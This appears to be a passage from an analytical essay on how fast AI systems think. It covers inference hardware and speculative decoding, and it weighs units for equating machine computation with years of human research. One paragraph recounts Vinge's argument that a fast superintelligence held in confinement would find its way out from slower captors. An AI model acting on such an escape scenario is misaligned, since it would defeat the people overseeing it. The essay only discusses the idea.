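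In August 2026 OpenAI began offering its GPT-5.6 Sol model on these wafers to a small group of customers. The model is too large for one wafer, so each wafer holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives speeds of up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Cerebras says that the weights and their precision are the same as in the standard service, so quality does not drop.

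When memory gets faster, language models speed up by a much smaller factor, because the other delays remain. Erdil estimates that doubling memory speed alone shortens the time per token by 20% or less when the text is short. His example is Groq, another maker of chips with on-chip memory. Its chips read up to 80 terabytes a second, 24 times the H100's rate, but in 2024 its service was only two to three times faster than the fastest one on Nvidia hardware.

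Whole tasks speed up less than the writing does. In tests that Cerebras published, GPT-5.6 Sol completed legal, financial and engineering tasks 5.6 times faster on the wafers than on the standard service. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it was 6.9 times faster. If the model wrote 14 times faster throughout the professional tasks, everything else, such as running code or opening files, had to account for only about 12% of the original time to reduce the overall gain to 5.6.

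Outside measurements confirm that wafers are much faster than GPUs. VentureBeat (2026) reports that Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot AI with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second in tests by Artificial Analysis. That was 6.7 times as fast as the next-fastest provider, which used GPUs and ran at about 146 tokens a second. The median provider ran at about 43. *Cerebras Inference* (Willison, 2024) reports that the same kind of wafer ran a Llama model with 70 billion weights at 450 tokens a second in August 2024. Kimi has 14 times as many weights, but it uses only a small fraction of them for each token.

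Clock speed becomes useful again in this design. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) explains that the company's newest system uses the same generation of wafer as the previous one, and doubles the speed of each answer mainly by giving the wafer more power and a faster clock. In its announcement, Cerebras (2026) puts the delay between wafers at as little as two microseconds. Extrapolating from internal tests, it also expects more than 1,000 tokens a second from models with over ten trillion weights. Nvidia has also adopted Groq's approach, and says that a rack of Groq-based chips is already in production (Tom's Hardware, *Hot Chips 2026*, 2026).

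Taalas, a start-up that AMD (2026) has agreed to buy, builds the weights into the circuit. Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that, in the company's own tests, Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, ran at 17,000 tokens a second, or 59 microseconds per token. The model has 32 layers, so at four multiplications per layer each step takes about 0.46 microseconds, a tenth of the 4.5-microsecond minimum that Erdil gives for the A100. That minimum is therefore a limit of general-purpose GPUs rather than of silicon.

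Taalas customers give up flexibility and quality. The chip runs only the model built into it, apart from small adjustments on top (CNX Software, 2026), and Taalas needs two months to turn a new model into a chip. The first chip also stores the weights in only three or six bits each, which Bajic admits makes the answers somewhat worse. Its model, Llama 3.1 8B, was never close to the leading models. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* reports about 12,000 tokens a second for a much larger model, DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion weights, but this figure comes from a simulation of a group of chips.

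### More than one token per pass

Software can also reduce the number of passes through the model. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It can check them in parallel because the draft already contains the tokens that come before each one. The software keeps the tokens before the first rejected one, replaces that token and starts a new draft. The rule for accepting a token compares the probabilities that the two models gave it, and ensures that the text has exactly the same probability distribution as if the large model had generated every token. The method needs extra arithmetic but does not reduce quality.

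If the large model accepts each token with probability *a* and the small model drafts *k* tokens at a time, Erdil gives the average yield as

tokens per pass = (1 − *a*^*k*) ÷ (1 − *a*).

He measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. At 80%, with five tokens per draft, each pass of the large model yields 3.4 tokens. If the large model takes ten milliseconds per pass and the small one takes one, five drafted tokens and one check take 15 milliseconds. That is 4.5 milliseconds per token kept, or 2.2 times faster than using the large model alone. Longer drafts help only up to a point. At 80% acceptance, even an endless draft would yield only five tokens per pass, because the large model rejects one token in five.

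Diffusion language models start from placeholders for a whole passage and improve all of it together over several passes, instead of writing one token at a time, so a hundred tokens may need far fewer than a hundred passes. Fewer passes take less time but leave less opportunity to correct mistakes. Mercury 2, a model of this type, writes more than 800 tokens a second, according to the online guide *Fastest AI in 2026*, but takes over two seconds to produce the first one. A 400-token answer would take about half a second to write, after a wait about four times as long.

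Storing each weight in half as many bits halves the amount of weight data to be read, and Erdil finds that this shortens the time per token by about 20%. The result is a less exact copy of the model. A model with fewer layers also answers sooner, but it is usually less capable.

The essayist Gwern argues in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that these speeds are still far from the physical limits. The essay suggests terser reasoning, programming languages with very compact notation, several short attempts in parallel, higher clock speeds with aggressive cooling, and circuits trained as a single mass of logic gates with no separate layers. Gwern guesses that together these changes could cut a programming task that took 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware to about ten milliseconds, a further 150-fold speedup. Nobody has combined them, though, and several involve shrinking the model, which would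 make it less capable. To compensate, Gwern suggests running ten fast copies and keeping the best answer.

### What customers pay for speed

Companies now sell the same model at different speeds and prices. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a standard price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Fast mode costs twice as much, and customers who can wait pay half. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists a typical speed of 84 tokens a second, about 56% faster than the 54 that Artificial Analysis reports for the standard-price version. The comparison is rough because the two companies measured separately. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI advertises up to 2.5 times the standard speed and guarantees more than 80 tokens a second in *Fast mode for API Customers*. Anthropic charged more for its fast mode. The software developer Simon Willison noted in February 2026 that long prompts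 to Claude Opus 4.6 in that mode would cost $60 per million input tokens and $225 per million output tokens, six times the ordinary price.

Fast answers are expensive because they leave less of the hardware for other people. Once a GPU has read a set of weights, it can use them for many requests before it reads the next set. For the 70-gigabyte model, reading the weights takes 300 times as long as the arithmetic for one request, so in principle one H100 could serve 300 people at 47 tokens a second each, the same speed it could give one person. In practice, the stored results for each conversation fill the memory, and communication between GPUs takes longer as the number of requests grows. A provider who wants faster answers has to use more GPUs and give each fewer requests.

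Erdil's figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, show how many fewer requests the same chips can serve when each request runs faster. An efficient set-up serves 58 requests at 61 tokens a second each on eight H100 GPUs. The highest possible speed is 122 tokens a second, with 48 H100s serving a single request. Those 48 GPUs could instead serve 348 requests at 61 tokens a second each. These are extremes, since the fast cluster could probably take on some more requests before it slowed down much.

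Customers still seem to want speed. To match 2024 market prices and speeds, Erdil had to assume that a token's value rises with about the cube of the speed at which it arrives, so tokens delivered twice as fast would be worth about eight times as much.

Newer hardware loses less of its total output when it serves each user faster. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a system of 72 linked GPUs, produced 20 times as many tokens in total as H100s when each user received 40 tokens a second, and 100 times as many when each received 120. OpenAI, however, designed its own chip, Jalapeño, to do as much work as possible per watt rather than to give faster answers. SemiAnalysis explains that OpenAI is short of electrical power for its data centres, not money or floor space, so it needs the most tokens per megawatt.

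### Total work and time to an answer

Erdil argues in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* that throughput is a better basis for comparison than clock speed, because one chip can serve so many slow streams. The leading language models of early 2024 needed 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token. Hardware that matched his estimate for the brain, 10^15 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), could in principle run them at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concludes that the models of the time, at 50 tokens a second, did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He proposes comparing the total computation of all brains and all AI systems. By his estimate, eight billion brains perform 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, and he would accept that AI had become faster in an important sense if the world's AI systems performed orders of magnitude more.

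Estimates of the brain's computing power are very uncertain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2020) gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for estimates based on the brain's mechanisms. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, but does not rule out much higher figures. Across that range, one H100 does the arithmetic of anywhere from a hundredth of a brain to a hundred brains.

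AI Impacts tried to avoid this uncertainty by measuring communication. It used traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a computer follows the links between points when searching a large random network. For the brain, AI Impacts counted each signal across a synapse as one link. It multiplied 180 to 320 trillion synapses by 0.1 to 2 firings a second and got 18 to 640 trillion TEPS. The best supercomputer in late 2014 reached 23 trillion, slightly more than the low estimate for the brain and about a thirtieth of the high one. The method assumes that following a link in the test is equivalent to sending a signal across a synapse, and it leaves out any communication inside a neuron.

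*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, makes a similar change for today's chips. It compares them by memory and communication between chips as well as by FLOP/s. The two added measures are closer to what slows language models down. TEPS still measures throughput, though, so a machine could match the brain's TEPS even if every signal took a long time to arrive.

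The main reply to Erdil is that serial speed brings results sooner. Suppose an answer needs a million tokens, each of which depends on the ones before it. At 50 tokens a second it takes five and a half hours, at 750 it takes 22 minutes, and at 17,000 it takes one minute. A thousand extra copies at 50 tokens a second don't shorten the wait unless someone can divide the problem.

That reply is right about waiting times, which a comparison of FLOP/s leaves out. But Erdil also had a point about speed itself when he noted that a language model at 50 tokens a second writes roughly 20 times as fast as a person can type, while a computer multiplies large whole numbers at least ten billion times faster than a person. The speedup has tended to be smaller for more general tasks. A machine can even match human ability but be slower. In 1997, chess programs on ordinary computers could play as well as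 the best humans, but only with orders of magnitude more time.

### A half-second thought

The argument from speed can use these delays instead of the clock tick. In the earlier example, a half-second thought took 100 neural steps. Suppose a machine also needs 100 steps, each a matrix multiplication in which a whole layer of artificial neurons adds up its inputs. The speedup then depends on how long each multiplication takes.

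| Time per machine step | Where the figure comes from | Time for the thought | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nanosecond | one tick of a 1 GHz clock | 100 nanoseconds | 5 million |
| 0.46 microseconds | Taalas chip, 8 billion weights | 46 microseconds | 11,000 |
| 1 microsecond | 1,000 ticks | 0.1 milliseconds | 5,000 |
| 4.5 microseconds | shortest multiplication on an A100 | 0.45 milliseconds | 1,100 |
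| 6.7 microseconds | 750 tokens a second, 200 steps per token | 0.67 milliseconds | 750 |
| 100 microseconds | efficient multiplication on an A100 | 10 milliseconds | 50 |

The 1,000-tick row uses Yudkowsky and Soares's allowance of 1,000 clock ticks per spike, but gives half their speedup because it assumes a neural step takes five milliseconds instead of ten. Erdil's efficient A100 takes 100,000 clock ticks per serial step, which is still 50 times as fast as the brain in this example.

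The Taalas chip achieves about the speedup that Yudkowsky and Soares estimated, but it runs a network with less than a twenty-thousandth as many connections as AI Impacts' lowest count for the brain. The row at 750 tokens a second is the closest guide for a leading model. The speedup in that row is based on an assumed 200 steps per token, because OpenAI does not publish the number of layers in GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model took twice as many steps at the same 750 tokens a second, it would complete each step in half the time. The speedup in the table would then double, but the text would not appear any sooner.

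## What counts as the same amount of work

A fast chip shortens the time a computation takes. But "thousands of years of intellectual work" is an amount of work, and measuring it requires defining a year of work. Harris did this by assuming that the machine is "no smarter" than a team of researchers, which equates its work with theirs. The speed ratio only scales up that assumed equivalence.

The premise is ambiguous because people judge cleverness partly by speed. Suppose a machine and a research team can each solve the same problems in a week. By that test, the machine is as clever as the team. But its fast circuits have already helped it reach that level, so multiplying by a million would count the speed twice. The multiplication works only if the machine makes as much progress with each step of reasoning as the researchers do, and takes those steps a million times faster. Checking whether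 a real machine does this requires a unit that applies to both people and machines.

### Counting operations

Arithmetic is the easiest work to count. At Erdil's ratio of ten billion to one for multiplying whole numbers, a laptop that spends a week multiplying does about 190 million years of human work. Nobody describes a laptop's output that way. A person with that much time would not spend it on multiplication, and much of the intellectual work in a calculation is deciding which sums are worth doing.

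Erdil prefers to compare machines and brains by throughput. One commenter on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* objected that operations per second means different things for a chip and a brain. A chip that performs a million operations a second can take in two million numbers and return a million results in that time. The brain's figure of 10^15 is an estimate of what goes on inside it, and nobody can use a brain to do that many sums a second. A machine might reach the same conclusions with far fewer operations, for example by skipping those that do not affect the answer. Erdil replied that the abilities of neural networks depend closely on how much computation goes into training and running them. He thought that the amount of computation needed today would still matter even if better software could one day run a model as good as GPT-4 on a tenth of it.

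His reply is a good reason to count operations when comparing similar systems, but it doesn't establish how to convert an amount of arithmetic into an amount of research. By his estimate, an H100 running a weather forecast for a week does about as much arithmetic as a brain does in that time, without doing any of a researcher's work.

### Counting words

Words seem closer to thought and give much smaller ratios, but the ratios depend on the human activity chosen for comparison. The New York Times (2024) reports that volunteers in a large Finnish study typed 51 words a minute on average, and a small fraction typed 120 or more. A model writing 20 words a second, Erdil's figure for early 2024, is 24 times as fast as the average typist and ten times as fast as someone typing 120 words a minute. It is only five times as fast as a reader, based on the 238 words a minute that Xie and Alanwar (2026)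 give for non-fiction in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* The services that now write 750 tokens a second raise these ratios about fifteenfold.

A commenter on Erdil's post made the same comparison for computer code. The commenter estimated that fifty tokens a second is about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 lines an hour, at least 100 times what an average programmer writes unaided, but conceded that the models of the time could produce little except routine code. Erdil answered that a fair comparison has to include quality, because a machine can produce random tokens extremely fast, and better tokens take longer. He thought it fair to call GPT-4 a faster thinker than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on any nontrivial task, even though GPT-4 was slower per token.

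Comparing words per second also ignores how many words a problem takes. A model that writes 50 tokens a second and needs 15,000 tokens of reasoning to find an answer takes five minutes. A person who sees the answer in one minute is five times faster, even though the model writes much faster than a person can.

### Ten bits a second

The bit, a unit from information theory, does not depend on language. It is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second. They count the different actions a person could take in a given time and ignore variation that does not affect the task.

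Their main example is an expert typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

How hard the typist hits the keys does not count toward the amount of work. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. That is about 2^10, so producing one of them amounts to making about ten yes-or-no choices.

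Slow fingers might explain such a low figure, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats in which people take in information before acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. The cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the competitor has to take in about 65 bits.

| Activity | Information taken in | Time | Bits per second |
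|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 65 bits | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |

Champions achieved these rates. Other activities in Zheng and Meister's survey have higher rates, including 28 to 45 bits a second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, but all are far below the roughly one billion bits a second that the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit.

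The main criticism is that the estimate omits what the body does without conscious thought. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", but he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Xie and Alanwar report that he and a colleague, Pruszynski, later published a comment accepting the limit for deliberate thought but not for the control of movement. The criticism therefore does not undermine the estimate for intellectual work.

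The choice of code matters more. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), a paper on animal and human communication, cites 39 bits a second for speech analysed as sounds and about 13 for speech analysed as words. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, notes that all existing estimates come from people using their natural bodies and a fixed set of controls. Different controls might give a different rate.

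By the typist's formula, a model that writes 20 words a second produces 100 bits a second, ten times the human rate. Zheng and Meister expect self-driving cars to think at kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a machine would be 100 times faster than a person and would do about two years of human work in a week, instead of 20,000.

Bits are a poor measure of intellectual work. A ten-page proof of 30,000 characters carries about 30,000 bits. An expert typist can type it in 50 minutes, even if the mathematician needed a year to find it. A high-definition film streams at about 5 million bits a second, half a million times the human rate of 10 bits a second, so a week of films would equal 9,600 years of human behaviour. Zheng and Meister's method rules out that comparison because it counts only bits that matter to a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* describes the measure as the uncertainty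 a person can remove each second about a task's outcome. So anyone who wants to count bits has to choose a task first.

### Comparing times on the same task

Another commenter on Erdil's post suggested leaving out the intermediate units and timing whole tasks. Under this approach, the speeds of two systems can be compared only on problems that both can solve. The commenter judged that the models of early 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster than people at the tasks both could do.

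Erdil objected that by this reasoning a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. He would say only that a machine is faster at a certain range of tasks. He argued that people care about the speed of AI thought because they expect it to speed up history, and being faster at easy tasks does not show that it will. The commenter proposed using the hardest tasks that both systems can solve. Sums are the only tasks that both a calculator and GPT-4 can do, so the calculator wins, but that result is not evidence about research. A machine that can do research on its own should be compared with researchers.

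This is the soundest of the four units, provided that both results meet the same standard. If a machine drafts a report in a minute and an expert spends a day correcting it, the finished report took a day and a minute. But each task gives its own ratio, so there is no single speedup by which to multiply a week of work unless the machine is faster by the same factor at everything a researcher does.

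One participant in the discussion did predict that AI would have a modest general speed advantage over people. The example was a future AI that runs a start-up as well as the best human founder working remotely. It would look up tax law, write job advertisements, search for offices and redesign the product at least 10 to 100 times faster than a person when it did not have to wait for other people. Erdil thought this claim was too vague. He would probably agree that some AI system, with enough computation, would be that much faster at any given task, but he expected the reason to be throughput or better software rather than the ratio between a chip's clock speed and a neuron's firing rate.

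### Machines that were good but slow

A commenter on Erdil's post wrote that in every known case where AI could do a task at all, it did so "far far faster than humans". If machines were always far faster at anything they could do as well as people, Harris would hardly need his speed ratio, because a machine with a researcher's ability would automatically be fast.

Erdil's counterexample was the strong but slow chess programs that ran on ordinary computers in 1997. Their ratings were only 2,400 to 2,500, below those of the best players, while Deep Blue, an IBM supercomputer, was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But a chess rating depends on the time allowed for each move. Erdil argued that with enough extra time these programs would have outplayed even Deep Blue, though he cited no match played on those terms.

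He also objected that the claim was true by definition. When Go programs reached the level of good amateurs, nobody announced that AI could play Go, although the same programs would have been superhuman with enough time. People waited until programs beat the best players at normal speed. If "can do the task" already means "can do it in the time a person takes", slow successes don't count.

A defender of the claim cited correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move. The defender argued that extra time had historically helped people more than programs, because people pick out the most important lines of play and follow them deeply, while a program has to search an exponentially growing number of positions. A home computer of the time might have had only 16 megabytes of memory, which also limited what it could do with extra time.

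Erdil replied that he had given the extra time only to the machine. A program that loses to people when both have the same time may just be slow, since a person slowed down tenfold would also lose. The defender thought that allowing the machine so much extra time made the comparison trivial, because an exhaustive search of every possible game would already be a superhuman player if it could run for longer than the universe will last.

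Another participant tried to find a version of the claim that was neither trivial nor false, and could not. In one attempt, they looked for a task that machines had done slowly at human level for a couple of decades without becoming fast. There seemed to be none, but computers got faster by orders of magnitude for most of that period anyway.

Erdil did see some truth in the narrower claim that the extra computation a machine needs to compete with the best humans falls steeply over time, so machines pass quickly from being much slower than people to being much faster. This claim about progress allows for a period in which a machine matches people's ability but works more slowly. The first AI to match a research team might need so much searching and checking that it takes longer than the team.

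### What people do in a year

People also learn during a year of research, so they work better by the end of it. A mind that ran a million times faster but learned nothing would repeat its first year's work about 20,000 times in a week. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person has taken in 30 million to 400 million words by the age of 20, which is 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer than a large language model sees in training. The model has therefore read far more, but the person learns far more from each page. It is hard to say how many human-years of work either advantage is worth.

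Memory depends on learning too. People can hold only about seven items in immediate memory, but one item can contain a lot of information. Chess masters remember a position as a few familiar groups of pieces, while beginners have to remember it piece by piece.

Colleagues spend much of the year talking to each other, and they get better at it. In experiments that Xie and Alanwar review, partners who repeatedly describe the same abstract figure to each other start with a long sentence and end with a couple of words. A research team develops the same kind of shorthand, so its year of work includes the time its members spent learning to communicate.

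Researchers also rely on tools that other people made, including ideas. In Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, the length of a definition written out in full grows exponentially with the number of layers of earlier definitions it uses, while the version people write stays about the same length. A mathematician who uses such a definition benefits from many years of earlier work in one line.

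Xie and Alanwar point out that a research paper turns a branching search into a single story, leaving out failed experiments and many practical details. Writing a paper-length text in a minute is therefore very different from doing the year of work behind a paper. As an alternative to the paper, Xie and Alanwar describe a package for AI agents that keeps the record of the search and the raw evidence. With it, agents correctly answered 94% of questions about the research in one test, up from 72%, and reproduced 64% of results in another, up from 57%.

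### Calendar years and working years

A million-fold speedup turns the 168 hours in a week into 168 million hours of thought. Even if the machine does everything a researcher does, the number of years of work this equals depends on whether a year means a calendar year of 8,766 hours or a typical working year of about 2,000.

| Unit | One week at a million-fold speedup | One week at 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
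| Calendar years of one mind | 19,200 | 190 |
| Working years of one person | 84,000 | 840 |
| Working years of one person, if the machine matches a team of ten | 840,000 | 8,400 |

Harris's 20,000 years are calendar years. His figure suits a machine that needs as much sleep and leisure as a person, which would work for about 38 million of its 168 million hours. A machine that never rests would do 4.4 times as much work, so his estimate is conservative on this point. It is even more conservative if each year means a year of the whole team's work.

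### Thinking and getting things done

Researchers at Stanford or MIT draw on laboratories, suppliers, libraries and colleagues at other universities, as well as their own minds. In *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, the writer Magnus Vinding argues that discussions of superintelligence often confuse cognitive abilities with the ability to achieve goals. He is replying to an essay by Lukas Gloor, who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Vinding objects that people use this broad definition when they talk about what an AI could accomplish, but mean only something like IQ when they explain how it would become more intelligent.

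He imagines that everyone wakes up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Cars would be no faster, and power stations would produce no more energy. People might improve their machines more quickly, but most machines already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so their efficiency could double only once or twice.

Harris's premise is ambiguous. If his machine is "no smarter" than the team in the sense that it thinks equally well, it does 20,000 years of thinking in a week, but that doesn't settle how much it achieves. If he means that it achieves as much as the team does with all its equipment, the equipment must also run a million times faster, and faster transistors don't by themselves speed up a laboratory.

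Vinding's examples are less persuasive for work whose product is reasoning. A proof, for example, does not need a more efficient engine, and AI systems have already produced important proofs. He also points out that economic growth stayed fairly stable, or fell slightly, during decades of exponential growth in computing power. That is weak evidence about a machine that could do everything a researcher's mind does, because the computers of those decades could not do that.

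### An exact copy of a mind

Defenders of the speed argument can avoid having to find a unit of work by imagining a whole brain emulation. In the passages that Vinding quotes, Gloor requires the emulation's outputs and internal states to match the brain's at every point. Each of its thoughts would therefore be one that the original person could have had, and if it ran 100 times faster, it would do 100 times as much thinking in an hour.

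Gloor imagines a hundred copies of the most productive AI scientists working together, fast enough to do years of research in weeks or days. That implies a speedup of roughly 50 to several hundred, far below a million. He would also periodically reset the copies to a well-rested state so that they could skip sleep. But a reset copy loses whatever it has learned since that state, and Gloor limits the idea to work that does not require forming memories. It would therefore be hard for emulations to reach the 84,000 working years in the table on any project where they need to remember their earlier work.

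Vinding replies that emulation may never be possible. Some sceptics doubt that a scan could capture how a living brain changes, or that a digital computer could simulate its physical complexity. He adds that the same hardware and energy could run simulations or design software instead, and that emulations might not be a much better use of them. This second objection concerns the value of the extra thinking, and it applies even if the emulation is perfect.

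Copying a mind exactly also does not copy its surroundings. At a million times human speed, a colleague who answers an email in an hour would seem to take 114 years, and a one-second calculation on an ordinary computer would seem to take eleven and a half days. To have a researcher's normal year, the emulation would need colleagues as fast as itself and computers a million times faster than today's. At 100 times human speed, the email reply would seem to take about four days, a delay most researchers could work around.

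Unlike emulations, language models are not copies of anyone's brain, so nobody can assume that an hour of their work equals any particular amount of a person's. They can match people on one task and do worse on another that people find no harder, and the only way to find this out is to test them on both.

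## What extra thinking time buys

Even a perfect copy of a researcher's mind that did 20,000 years of thinking in a week would make 20,000 years of progress only if its last year were as productive as its first. The classic reason for doubt comes from Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), which imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed. The dog would presumably still know no arithmetic after a thousand years.

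### Speed and quality

Vinge did think that speed could matter a great deal. His dog example came from an argument that nobody could keep a superintelligent machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners in their own homes, with only a narrow data link to captors who thought a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoners would find a way out within a few years of their own time. He considered a mind with only this advantage in speed weakly superhuman. He expected "strong superhumanity" to be profoundly different, and thought it the better guide to the future.

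Vinge also guessed that a fast mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, and that a mind that never grew would come to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At a million times human speed, 3,000 years pass in about 26 hours, so if the machine in Harris's talk never grew, it would be repeating itself by the second day of its week. Vinge had no measurements to support these guesses, but they suggest that the value of extra thinking time depends heavily on whether the mind can grow.

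Bostrom makes a similar distinction between speed superintelligence and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5* summarises the second as a mind that can do intellectual tasks people cannot manage in practice, though it need not be any faster at the tasks they can. The two kinds of mind differ in what Bostrom calls direct reach, the problems each can solve as it stands. He thinks their indirect reach is the same, because either could eventually build the other. People, unlike dogs, design AI systems, so a fast enough researcher might design a better mind.

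Higher-quality thinking can also look like faster thinking. Vinge points out that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to try each variation in the real world. People can try out possibilities in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster. The gain came from this better method, since human neurons are not thousands of times faster than a dog's.

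### Returns in chess, Go and forecasting

Chess programs offer the cleanest measurements of what longer thinking is worth. Players have Elo ratings, and the difference *d* between two ratings predicts the stronger player's average score, counting a draw as half a win:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) reports that the engineers who built Deep Blue expected 200 more Elo points for every tenfold increase in the machine's speed. Making a machine ten times faster lets it examine as many extra positions per move as giving it ten times as long, so the estimate also applies to thinking time. That is about 60 points per doubling, so a program given twice as long as an otherwise identical opponent would score about 59% of the points.

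Thompson and colleagues then collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in computing, or 73 per doubling. They found much the same in Go, and similar patterns in weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In each field, steady gains took exponential growth in computing. Written for thinking time, the relationship is

result = starting result + gain per doubling × log₂(time ÷ starting time).

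A million is about 2^20, so a million-fold increase is worth roughly 20 doublings.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Gain from a million-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Deep Blue team's estimate | 200 Elo points | 60 | 1,200 |
| Chess programs, 1957–2019 | 242 Elo points | 73 | 1,450 |
| Go programs since 1990 | 246 Elo points | 74 | 1,480 |
| Temperature forecast, three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 0.1°F | 2°F |
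| Predicted protein structures | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2 | 40 |
| BP's success rate in offshore drilling | 43 percentage points | 13 | 258 |

The last row is impossible, since no company can strike oil more than 100% of the time. A logarithmic trend on a scale with a ceiling has to flatten eventually, so the million-fold column shows what the formula implies and is not a forecast. The protein figure is also weak because it comes from only five systems.

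Chess shows why such returns diminish. If each player has ten options per turn, a program must evaluate 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Each further move multiplies the number of positions by ten. In weather forecasting, doubling a model's resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the computing. A million times the computing would shrink the American model's 13-kilometre grid to 130 metres, a hundredfold improvement.

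If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of thinking time brings the same gain, and the last doubling takes half of the total time. A chess machine that thought for one of Harris's weeks would spend the second half of it, nearly 10,000 subjective years, gaining its last 60 rating points. A speedup of 10,000 gives about 13 doublings and a speedup of a million gives about 20, so lowering the estimate of thinking speed a hundredfold reduces the gain by only about a third.

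The gains are still large. An extra 1,200 points would raise a club player from 1,500 to 2,700, close to the human record of 2,882, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014. The gains look logarithmic partly because Elo ratings are themselves logarithms of the odds of winning. At 200 points per tenfold increase in thinking time, the odds grow with the square root of the time, so a million times the time turns an even match into odds of 1,000 to 1. Whether to treat this as 20 small steps, one for each doubling of time, or as a thousandfold improvement in the odds depends on how much a win is worth.

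These trends also reflect improvements in software, not just extra thinking time, because Thompson and colleagues compared different programs from different years. Their statistical analysis attributes 88% of the variation in chess strength to computing power, but the effects of hardware and software are hard to separate this way when both improve together. They rely instead on engineers' tests, such as letting a weather model that normally runs for one hour run for two. The Deep Blue estimate is a better guide to the effect of extra time alone, and it happens to be close to the historical trend.

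### Longer reasoning in language models

A language model can think for longer by writing more tokens before it answers, or by making many attempts. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 system that wrote programs for coding contests, is a rare real example of a millionfold increase in attempts. Its success rate was close to zero with one attempt and over 15% with a thousand, and a further thousandfold increase, to a million attempts, roughly doubled it to over 30%.

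Making many attempts at a problem helps most when a computer can check the answers, as it can with code. Brown and colleagues (2024) found in *Large Language Monkeys* that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt often rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of attempts. But without an automatic check, the usual methods of picking one answer stopped improving after several hundred attempts, so a system could produce the right answer and fail to select it.

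Lengthening a single chain of reasoning has given smaller gains. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) extended their model's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. Its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 50% to 57%. The gains levelled off after about six extensions, and too many extensions could lead the model into repetitive loops, like Vinge's tape.

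Longer reasoning can even make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) gave models simple questions padded with irrelevant details. One question described a person with an apple and an orange, gave a probability that the apple was of a particular variety, and asked how many fruits the person had. On such tasks, some models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant details. The researchers chose tasks that would bring out these failures, so the result doesn't mean that longer reasoning usually hurts.

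The philosopher Toby Ord found a similar levelling-off in data from METR, a research group that tests AI models. METR measures a system's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the system has a 50% chance of completing it. On METR's chart for its GPT-5 results, each AI agent's horizon rises with spending on computing, then stops rising. The human line climbs steadily, since an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. Ord notes that this is unsurprising, because human working time defines the scale. The chart is good evidence that extra computing eventually stopped helping those agents, but it provides no evidence that eight times as much human thought yields eight times as much progress.

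### Agents with days to work

In 2024, METR used its RE-Bench to compare human experts and AI agents on seven machine-learning engineering problems under different time limits. With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so this was partly a test of repeated attempts rather than one long train of thought.

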